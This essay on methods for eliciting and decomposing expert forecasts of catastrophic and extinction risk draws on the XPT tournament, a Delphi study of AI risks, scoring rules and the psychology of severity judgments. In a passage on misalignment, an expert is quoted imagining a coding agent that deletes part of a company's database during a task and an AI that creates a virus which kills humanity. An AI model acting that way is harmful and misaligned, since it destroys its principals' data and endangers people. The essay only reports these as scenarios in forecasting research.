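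People make similar mistakes with their own estimates. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

Adding up a century of 1% yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. People often underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and this error is well documented. Asking for the chance over ten years as well as by 2100 is an easy way to catch it.

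Separating occurrence from severity also helps forecasters estimate small probabilities. In the XPT, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the median superforecaster put it at 9%, and people have some practice with probabilities in that range. A forecaster who would struggle to tell 0.1% from 0.01% may be able to say that a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it does. Karger and colleagues recommend diagrams of conditional steps partly for this reason. But people often give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole, so an analyst should also ask directly for the chance of extinction and show the forecaster any mismatch.

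### Paying for forecasts that no one can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score if they report what they really believe. Karger and colleagues compare two. If f is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred, then

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

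Logarithmic score = ln(f), from 0 (best) to −∞ (worst)

Suppose that one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.96 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | Almost 0 | Almost 2 | Almost 0 | −13.8 |

Under the Brier rule, the two forecasters get nearly the same score whatever happens, so neither has much reason to work out whether 1% or one in a million is closer. If the event occurs, the logarithmic rule gives the forecaster who said one in a million a much worse score, and one who had called it impossible could never make up the loss with later forecasts. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for extreme risks. They reject a proposal to penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates because underestimates have worse consequences.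 They think forecasters should report what they believe, and policymakers should then decide how cautious to be.

Neither rule helps much if the event almost never happens. Even if a hundred independent events each have a 1% chance of occurring, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of them occurs, and a forecaster who said one in a million for each would then score slightly better than one who said 1%. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 would be scored too late to motivate anyone, and nobody would be alive to be paid if extinction occurred.

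*Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait for an outcome by paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts. The organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each predicts the other's median forecast. They can learn their scores within days, even if the question is about 2100. If forecasters can't collude or settle on an easy number such as 50%, each one's best strategy should be to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence, which means studying it herself.

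Karger described a trial of reciprocal scoring to Rodriguez and Harris. The researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and asked them about events whose outcomes would soon be known. They gave one group no incentive to be accurate, paid another for accuracy, and paid the third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. So reciprocal scoring can apparently replace scoring against real outcomes on short-range questions. But the third group was predicting the answers of superforecasters, who have a proven record on such questions, and no group has a proven record on extinction.

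Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception. The incentives can make this worse. Suppose everyone believes that an event has a 1% chance because they have read the same flawed study. One forecaster then finds the flaw and concludes that the chance is 10%. If she thinks the others will miss it, she earns more by answering 1%, so she has a reason to withhold what the organiser would most like to know. It would be wise to ask forecasters separately for their own opinions.

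In the XPT, participants gave their own long-range forecasts without any reward for accuracy, and also predicted the answers of the superforecasters and the experts. The published figures are mainly the unrewarded forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. But people who were strongly concerned about AI also tended to overestimate how concerned everybody else was. The pattern may therefore simply show that people with unusual views think their views are more common than they are, rather than that better forecasters were less worried.

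### How the forecasts have done so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* evaluates participants' forecasts on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

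The two groups tied overall but made large errors in particular fields. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
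| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts were even further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate on AI, where change came quickly. This is some reason to take the experts more seriously on how fast AI will improve. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which also depends on how people use and control it.

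The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. The 38 questions are essentially the test that Cooke's model requires, with questions taken from related subjects. Weighting participants by their results would probably change the tournament's long-range figures very little.

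Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend formula. This result does not justify using the formulas to forecast catastrophes, because a rule that nothing will change gives every unprecedented disaster a probability of zero and will appear accurate until one happens.

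Evidence about longer forecasts is scarcer. Tetlock and colleagues revisited predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they imagined a nuclear war. The samples were small, and the forecasters had little time to think. The events were also fairly common, with a 5% to 25% chance of change over 25 years. So expertise can help over decades in some fields, but the study cannot show that it helps with events as rare as extinction.

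### Whether governments should use the numbers

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory of how the event comes about. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers have a well-tested theory of asteroid impacts. Nobody has either for extinction from AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and no one can check whether that judgment is any good. Narayanan and Kapoor say a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a better justification.

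Much of the evidence supports those who doubt these probability estimates. We can't yet tell from forecasters' records whose long-range estimates to believe, and changing how the question is asked can change the public's answer by a factor of several hundred thousand. Karger himself says that if people forecast a set of one-in-a-billion events, almost certainly none will occur and no one will learn who was right.

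Karger argues for collecting the numbers anyway because people who debate policy already rely on forecasts without stating them. Participants in a congressional hearing on AI risk assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, but rarely say how large they think it is. With published figures to start from, a critic can say that she is much less worried than the experts and explain what she thinks they missed. Karger compares collecting these forecasts to running surveys of expected inflation, as economists have done for decades. The comparison is too favorable to extinction forecasts, since anyone can check an inflation forecast within a year or two. But he is right that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on one, and that refusing makes it harder to see where two people disagree.

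Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger against using one of these figures in a cost-benefit calculation. For such calculations, Karger advises trying both groups' figures and being wary of any conclusion that changes. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it would save 24 million expected lives if the risk is 3%, and 2.4 million if it is 0.3%. Many governments would pay a great deal for either. At the public's second answer, 1 in 30 million, it would save about 27. For such a decision, finding out how to ask the question could matter more than deciding which group to believe.

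## Asking how bad the event would be

Suppose a group of experts agrees on a 7% chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people by 2100. Both a war that kills 11 million and one that kills everybody would count. To find out how severe a war they have in mind, an analyst has to ask them to suppose that the event has happened and estimate the harm.

### Supposing that it has happened

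It is hard to ask about severity alone, because an expert who thinks a nuclear war very unlikely may let that doubt affect her answer too, and so count it twice. It helps to have her imagine that it is the day the death toll passes 10 million and that she knows nothing else about the war. The description must not give away the outcome. For example, if she imagines reading about the war in a history book, she can infer that somebody survived to write it.

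The expert also has to consider every kind of war that could kill 10 million people, weighted by how likely it is. Suppose she thinks three-quarters of such wars would be regional, with no chance of causing extinction, and the rest would be all-out wars with a 2% chance of causing it. Her conditional probability of extinction is then a quarter of 2%, or 0.5%. If she pictured only an all-out war, she would answer 2%, four times what her own beliefs imply.

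Supposing that an event has happened also means giving up any belief that conflicts with it. For example, someone who thinks AI systems will stay weak for the rest of the century may say that AI could never kill everyone. But if an AI system has already killed a tenth of humanity, that person was wrong about how weak AI would be. Their estimate of severity should take this into account, and it may be much higher than their present view of AI suggests.

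### Quantiles and severity ladders

One way an analyst can ask about severity is to fix the probabilities and ask for death tolls. The expert thinks a toll of 12 million has a 5% chance of being too high, 100 million is as likely to be too high as too low, and 4 billion has a 95% chance of being too high. Statisticians call these figures *quantiles*.

Three quantiles don't determine the probabilities between them. To estimate the expert's probability that the war kills at least 800 million people, the analyst has to interpolate between her middle and top figures. The answer is about 25% if he treats each doubling of the death toll as an equal step, and about 42% if he treats each extra million deaths as an equal step. Doublings seem the better choice for tolls that range so widely, but the expert hasn't endorsed either method. Her quantiles also give almost no information about extinction.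 They show only that she gives it at most a 5% chance, which could mean 4% or one in a million.

Alternatively, the analyst can use a severity ladder, fixing the death tolls and asking for a probability for each. This suits extinction better because the analyst can make it the top rung. The same expert puts the chance of the event by 2100 at 10% and fills in the middle column below. Multiplying each figure by 10% gives the last column.

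| Level of harm | Chance of at least this much, if the event happens | Chance of at least this much by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths | 100% | 10% |
| 100 million deaths | 50% | 5% |
| 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity | 20% | 2% |
| 4 billion deaths, half of humanity | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The last column gives five points on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. Subtracting the probability at one rung from the probability at the rung below gives the chance that the outcome falls between them. For instance, she thinks the war has a 30% chance of killing between 100 million and 800 million people.

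Some mistakes are easy to spot. The middle column must start at 100%, because the lowest rung is the event itself, and the percentages can never rise from one rung to the next, because each rung is a special case of the one before. If the analyst has also asked for quantiles, the two sets of answers should match. They match here, since her median was 100 million deaths and she gives a 50% chance to at least 100 million.

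Other mistakes show up only when the analyst asks about the steps. Dividing 0.5% by 5% gives a 10% chance that a war which had killed half of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone else. She may decide that this is far too high. Her direct estimate of the probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 is another check. If it is 1%, it is twenty times the figure in the table. To keep both the 1% and her 10% for the event, she would have to raise her conditional probability of extinction from 0.5% to 10%. She should decide which figure to change, since the analyst can't know which of them she believes.

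### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues used a similar scale in their Delphi study of AI. They surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose workings people can't interpret.

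For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, and damage to privacy and to democracy.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | None, or less than $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
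| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The experts did this once for business as usual and once for a world in which people make pragmatic efforts against the risks. In later rounds they saw charts of everybody's answers. The survey form already contained their own earlier ratings, which saved time but probably also made it easier to leave those ratings unchanged.

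Under business as usual, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest mean severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | Catastrophic harm, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
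| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Mitigation lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but no risk fell below a 5% chance of catastrophe. Environmental harm and inequality stayed above 10%, as did the three risks in the table. The study can't show whether the experts thought mitigation would prevent disasters or make them smaller, because either belief shifts their answers down the same scale.

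The mean severity scores are less informative than the probabilities. Competition and dangerous capabilities have the same mean, but the panel gave dangerous capabilities a probability of catastrophe about five percentage points higher. The mean also treats every step on the scale as equal, even though going from negligible to minor may mean a few more injuries and going from severe to catastrophic may mean millions more deaths.

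Adding up the 18 probabilities also doesn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated, and some of the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would belong under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities".

The format may also have raised the figures. People who are unsure tend to spread their points over whatever boxes they are given, and an even spread over five boxes puts 20% on catastrophe. The panel didn't simply spread its points evenly, since that would give a mean of 3.0, but a form with three levels below "substantial" and one above it might have produced lower figures. Saeri and colleagues also mention that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, which could inflate the figures.

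The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Their typical expected harm was close to "substantial", but they differed sharply over how many points to give to "catastrophic". They disagreed more about risks with few precedents, such as misalignment (AI systems that act against human goals) and dangerous capabilities, than about risks such as cybercrime. The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows only how precisely the study estimated the panel's average, and individual experts could be much further apart.

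### Whether the spread concerns magnitude or occurrence

Saeri and colleagues noticed that the panel gave many points both to catastrophe and to the middle of the scale. They read this as uncertainty about "the magnitude of harm rather than its occurrence". If they are right, experts mostly accept that AI will do harm but are unsure how much.

The scale makes this hard to establish, because its lowest level covers both no harm and a little harm. Two experts can disagree about whether misalignment will occur and still give identical answers. One who thinks misaligned AI won't exist by 2030 would put her points on "negligible", and so would a colleague who expects plenty of it but thinks it will be harmless.

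Still, the published averages allow a partial test. For dangerous capabilities, the mean severity was 3.49 and the share given to catastrophe was 21.5%. The share given to "negligible" is highest if all the remaining points went to "severe", since those pull the mean up the most. Writing n for the negligible share and s for the severe share,

n + s = 0.785

1 × n + 4 × s + 5 × 0.215 = 3.49

which gives s = 0.54 and n = 0.24. So the panel put at most about 24% on "negligible" and at least 76% on something worse. The same sum gives a limit of 23% or 24% for the other four risks in the table. On average, then, these experts did think that more than negligible harm was likely, as Saeri and colleagues say.

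Damage of $10,000, anywhere in the world over five years, is enough to count as more than negligible. Almost everyone who has heard of AI-assisted fraud could agree that AI will cause that much damage, whatever they think about larger disasters.

In a comment on misalignment, one expert described a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while trying to complete a task, costing perhaps thousands of dollars. The expert also imagined an AI system that creates a virus in a laboratory while trying to solve a human problem, after which the virus leaks and kills humanity. The study counts both as misalignment. Someone could be certain that the database accident will happen but doubt that the laboratory accident ever will, and this scale would record that doubt about occurrence as a low estimate of severity.

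Some experts' comments also suggest that they were thinking about whether the event would occur. An AI-written summary that the researchers showed the panel in the last round describes a disagreement over misalignment. Some experts thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others thought it implausible with current designs. Another expert expected many small failures by narrow systems, so they spread the points out. This expert explained that their answer would have been closer to all or nothing if they had been thinking of a single superintelligent system.

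Averaging the answers hides such differences. If a panel's average is 50% for "negligible" and 50% for "severe", each member may be evenly torn, or half may be sure the event would be negligible and the other half sure it would be severe. The study's data are public, so anyone could check the individual answers to see which is closer to the truth.

Saeri and colleagues' interpretation therefore seems right for fraud and discrimination, which are already doing harm, but unproven for misalignment and dangerous capabilities. A clearer survey would define an event for each risk, such as an AI system killing at least 1,000 people by acting against its developers' intentions. It would ask experts for the probability of that event, then ask them to assume it had happened and divide 100 points among higher levels of harm. It would also split the catastrophic level, which runs from 1 million deaths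 to the end of humanity, because two experts who both gave it 20% could disagree completely about extinction.

### How severity leaks into probability

Even with good questions, people's views about how bad an event would be can affect how likely they say it is. Psychologists first studied this with words such as "unlikely". *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment by Elke Weber and Denis Hilton. Participants read that a doctor had used the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, then estimated the numerical probability the doctor had in mind. Their answers depended partly on how bad the condition was.

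Warts, ulcers and skin cancer also differ in how common they are, which makes this experiment hard to interpret. Weber and Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), concluded that both severity and commonness mattered, and that neither accounted for all of the effect. In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner largely avoided this problem by describing the same physical event with the same phrase and varying only its consequences. Readers told that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" took this to mean a higher probability if the rise would make an island disappear than if high cliffs protected the island.

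These experiments are about how people interpret someone else's words. A reader may suspect that a doctor is softening bad news and reasonably adjust for it. An expert who gives her own estimate as a number has no such adjustment to make. But Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, found that severity can affect people's own estimates too. Even when participants saw an unambiguous display of the probability, they judged an event that somebody could control to be more likely when its outcome was extremely bad than when it was more neutral.

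Harris and colleagues explain it by the costs of being wrong. If a forecaster underestimates the chance of a disaster that someone could have prevented, people may die. If she overestimates it, they may only waste some money. It then makes sense to err on the high side. Suppose that each percentage point of underestimation costs k times as much as a point of overestimation. Her expected cost is lowest if she gives the figure that she thinks has a

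k / (k + 1)

chance of being too high. Suppose she is unsure what a fully informed forecaster would say, and thinks any figure from 0% to 10% equally likely. If both errors cost the same, k is 1 and she should say 5%. If underestimates are nine times as costly, she should say 9%.

Two experts with the same evidence about nuclear war could therefore answer 5% and 9% just because the first thinks the war would be survivable and the second doesn't. An analyst would record a disagreement about whether the war will occur, although the experts disagree only about its severity. On this account, the expert who said 9% answered a question about how cautious to be and didn't misjudge the evidence. She might give a different number if the analyst made clear that someone else was responsible for caution.

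Another explanation is that a general feeling about a technology may influence separate judgments about it. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues reported that people tend to judge a technology they like as both low in risk and high in benefit, and that the pattern was stronger when people had to answer quickly. In a further experiment, many people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits then judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. But the participants rated "risk" as a whole, so the results don't show whether the feeling changed their view of how likely harm was, how bad it would be, or both.

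Severity can also influence professional forecasters' judgments of likelihood, though the evidence is mixed. Psychologists working with weather services in Southeast Asia told forecasters the numerical chance that heavy rain would have a particular impact. The forecasters then marked a box on a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, so they could report a severe impact without raising its likelihood. In the main experiment, which had 213 participants, those in Indonesia and Vietnam still chose higher likelihoods for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated chance. There was no clear effect in Malaysia or the Philippines. An earlier pilot with 150 people had found the effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, so national differences probably explain little of the variation in results.

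When asked about an example, 71% of the forecasters in the main experiment said they would never raise the likelihood in this way. Their answers had no measurable relation to what they had done. An analyst therefore can't rule out the problem by asking experts whether they are raising the likelihood.

### Keeping the two answers apart

The simplest safeguard is to use numbers instead of words, both in the experts' estimates and in their written reasons. Some people take "unlikely" to mean 5% and others 50%. Words can even distort people's memory of a number they have already seen. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which people chose words to describe the chance of catching malaria on a trip. Those who thought the trip was to Calcutta chose stronger words than those who thought it was to Honolulu, and later remembered the numerical probability as higher.

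Stating probabilities as numbers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same number can seem larger or smaller depending on the context. Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts, such as 70%, and found that context still changed how certain the event seemed to them. In other experiments, people rated the same numerical probability, such as 1 in 1,000, as larger for hazards that could cause a catastrophe. This matters less to an analyst who only records the number, but an expert who reads a colleague's 1% estimate for extinction may see it as larger than 1% for something mild, and adjust her own estimate accordingly.

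Harris and colleagues attribute the effect to the consequences of error, so it should also help to remind experts of the division of labour that Karger and colleagues favour, in which policymakers, not forecasters, decide how cautious to be. A reminder takes little effort, but it won't help if this explanation is wrong.

Another option is to ask the two questions in separate sessions. Some indirect evidence for this comes from the weather forecasters, who in part of the experiment issued one warning three days before a storm and another a day before. In Indonesia and Vietnam, they gave the later warning a higher likelihood if the earlier one had been for a severe impact, even though the final information was equivalent. So considering a severe impact can influence a later answer about likelihood, though part of this effect may have been sensible, since an earlier forecast still carries some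 information. The experiment also doesn't show that a week's gap would be long enough, especially for people whose work involves thinking about extinction.

A survey can separate the two questions further by using two panels, one to estimate how likely the event is and the other to estimate how bad it would be. No expert answers both questions, so answering one can't affect how they answer the other. This is a serious drawback for studying disagreement, because the analyst can't multiply one expert's two answers, compare the result with that expert's direct estimate of extinction, or tell whether the experts who expect a war also expect it to be worse.

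Varying the order of the questions can show whether thinking about severity changes experts' estimates of how likely the event is. Half the experts, chosen at random, answer the question about occurrence first, and the other half answer the question about severity first. If the median estimate of the chance of nuclear war is 5% in the first group and 8% in the second, thinking about severity probably raised it. With only a dozen experts, though, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Finding no gap wouldn't prove that the answers are independent either, since the experts knew roughly how bad a nuclear war would be before the survey began.

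For a small group, the best compromise is probably to have everyone give a numerical estimate of the event's likelihood first, and of its severity on another day. The aim should not be to remove every connection between the two estimates, because some connections are real. Under nuclear deterrence, for example, the expected severity of a war may make it less likely.

### Asking what the loss would matter

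Two experts who give the same answers on every rung may still disagree about how much the top rung matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between the first two, but he considered the difference between the last two much greater, because the survivors of the less deadly war might rebuild, and civilisation could last far longer than it has so far.

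Counting deaths supports the majority view. If 8 billion people are alive, a catastrophe that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and one that kills everyone kills 80 million more. The first difference is 99 times as large, so anyone who agrees with Parfit that the second difference is greater has to care about something besides the number of deaths.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about other people's views on 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British student populations. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its extinction, but they didn't generally find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone but let the survivors recover. In a blog post with the same main title, Schubert (2019) writes that many researchers who study such threats, by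 contrast, think extinction would be much worse.

The participants' answers depended a good deal on how the researchers described the scenario. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the species was an animal, when human extinction involved less direct harm, when it meant losing a utopian future, or when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering. Another possibility is that many people hadn't formed a view about the distant future until somebody asked them. Either way, a question that doesn't mention the future will partly measure whether people happen to think of it.

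To find out only how bad an expert thinks an event would be, an analyst has to specify all the relevant facts in the question. Suppose the question describes a catastrophe that kills 99% of people but doesn't say that the survivors recover. An expert who expects them to die out will treat the catastrophe as delayed extinction, and her factual belief will look like a value judgment. The question should also state how long humanity would otherwise last and what life would be like. The analyst can then vary these details to see which ones change the answer.

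A choice between two programmes can turn the judgment into a number. One programme would remove a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, after which the survivors rebuild within a few centuries. The other would remove an x% chance of extinction. The expert says what x would have to be for the two programmes to be equally worth funding. If she judges them by the expected harm they prevent, then

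badness of extinction ÷ badness of 99% dead = 10 / x

Someone who counts only deaths should answer 9.9%, which makes extinction about 1.01 times as bad. An answer of 1% makes it ten times as bad, and an answer of 0.01% makes it a thousand times as bad. Very small probabilities are hard to judge, so if an expert answers 0.01%, the analyst should also ask her directly whether she means a ratio of a thousand.

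It is best to ask this question last. Someone who thinks extinction would be a thousand times worse than losing 99% of humanity has more reason to fear underestimating the probability of extinction, and reminding her of that before she gives her forecasts might raise her estimates.

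## Calculating how much of a disagreement lies in each question

If two people have answered both questions about the same event, an analyst can calculate how much of the gap between their extinction forecasts comes from each question. The calculation needs only division and logarithms, but suitable data is harder to find because many surveys cover only one level of harm. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions about two levels of harm, for nuclear weapons and for AI. Their forecasts make a good worked example and allow a partial test of the contrast Witt drew between the two fields.

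### The tournament's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields among the XPT's 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reverses these two numbers, which must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

The experts were volunteers. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that quotes the full report. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about extinction, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect who signed up rather than what experts in general believe.

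*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)* describes how the debate worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again.

The prizes rewarded persuasive arguments, good guesses about other people's answers and, as Astral Codex Ten points out, correct forecasts of smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange. The superforecasters guessed other people's answers better than the experts did, but Hadshar attributes their lead to their guesses about other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at guessing the experts' answers.

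Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, discuss why so few participants changed their minds. They would find this puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by events. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the risk. After eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. An analyst can't split that gap in the same way, because the figures cover both extinction and a collapse lasting a million years as a single outcome.

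Participants in the XPT stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so their AI figures may be far from what they think today. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts three years later, but the highest level of harm in their survey doesn't separate extinction from lesser disasters.

These are the XPT's final medians for 2100, with "catastrophe" again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

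| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

All the superforecaster figures come from 88 people. Thirteen nuclear experts answered both nuclear questions. Thirty AI experts answered the question about an AI catastrophe, and 29 answered the one about extinction.

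### Splitting the gap

Let p be a group's probability of a catastrophe and s its conditional severity, here the probability of extinction given a catastrophe. The group's probability of extinction is p × s. Dividing the experts' figure (E) by the superforecasters' (S) gives

risk_E / risk_S = (p_E / p_S) × (s_E / s_S)

So the gap in extinction risk is the gap in occurrence multiplied by the gap in severity. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

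log(risk_E / risk_S) = log(p_E / p_S) + log(s_E / s_S)

Each question's share of the disagreement is its term on the right divided by the total on the left. The shares are the same for any base of logarithm.

The tournament asked for the probability of extinction outright, not for the probability of extinction given a catastrophe, so s has to come from division. For nuclear weapons it is 0.074 / 4 = 1.85% for the superforecasters and 0.55 / 8 = 6.9% for the experts. The experts' probability of a catastrophe is 2 times the superforecasters', and their conditional severity is 3.7 times as high. Multiplying the two gives the 7.4-fold gap in extinction risk. In base 10,

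occurrence share = log(2) / log(7.43) = 0.301 / 0.871 = 35%

and severity accounts for the other 65%.

For AI, s is 17.8% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The same calculation gives

occurrence share = log(5.63) / log(7.89) = 0.751 / 0.897 = 84%

which leaves 16% for severity. The last row of the table below uses the tournament's forecasts for all causes together, a 9% chance of catastrophe and 1% of extinction for the superforecasters, and 20% and 6% for the experts.

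| | Gap in occurrence | Gap in severity | Gap in extinction risk | Occurrence share | Severity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 2.0-fold | 3.7-fold | 7.4-fold | 35% | 65% |
| AI | 5.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 7.9-fold | 84% | 16% |
| All causes | 2.2-fold | 2.7-fold | 6.0-fold | 45% | 55% |

These shares are calculated from the published medians and were not reported by the tournament. On these figures, the two groups seem to have disagreed about AI mainly over whether a catastrophe would happen, and about nuclear weapons mainly over whether a catastrophe, if it happened, would kill nearly everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly noted that the groups were further apart on nuclear extinction than on nuclear catastrophe, and suggested that they may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict.

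These medians fit both predictions drawn from Witt's contrast. The groups were closer on nuclear catastrophe than on AI catastrophe, and their dispute over AI was mostly about whether a catastrophe would occur. But the gap on extinction is almost as large for nuclear weapons as for AI, so people still disagreed about whether the bomb could end humanity after nearly eighty years of agreeing that it works. This is only a partial test, because Witt was writing about disagreement within a field, and these figures compare each field's experts with outsiders.

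The same division can compare one group's forecasts for two risks. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Their forecasts therefore imply that an AI catastrophe would be nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. The experts' forecasts imply that it would be nearly four times as likely.

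These severities may all be a little too high, because the extinction forecast also covers extinctions too slow to count as a catastrophe.

### Ratios and percentage points

The Forecasting Research Institute says in its announcement that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. It is measuring the gaps in percentage points, and the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts is 2.62 points for AI and 0.476 points for nuclear weapons, which makes the AI gap more than five times as large. The two gaps are nearly equal when measured as ratios of one group's forecast to the other's.

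Both measures are correct, but they suit different purposes. Estimating how many lives a policy would save requires percentage points, because going from 1% to 2% adds a thousand times as many expected deaths as going from 0.001% to 0.002%. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes are the same size. But percentage points are awkward for dividing up a disagreement, because the share assigned to each question depends on which question is calculated first.

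Suppose an analyst starts with the superforecasters' nuclear figures and replaces them with the experts' figures one at a time. She has no good reason to prefer either order, but the order changes how much of the rise in extinction risk she attributes to occurrence. If she changes the probability of a catastrophe first, the risk goes from 0.074% to 0.148%, and changing the severity then takes it to 0.55%, so occurrence explains 16% of the rise. If she changes the severity first, the risk goes from 0.074% to 0.275% and then to 0.55%, so occurrence explains 58%.

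Occurrence explains most of the AI gap in either order, 67% in one and 94% in the other. The nuclear result is less secure because the order determines which question looks more important. Averaging the two orders attributes 37% of the nuclear gap and 81% of the AI gap to occurrence, close to the logarithmic shares.

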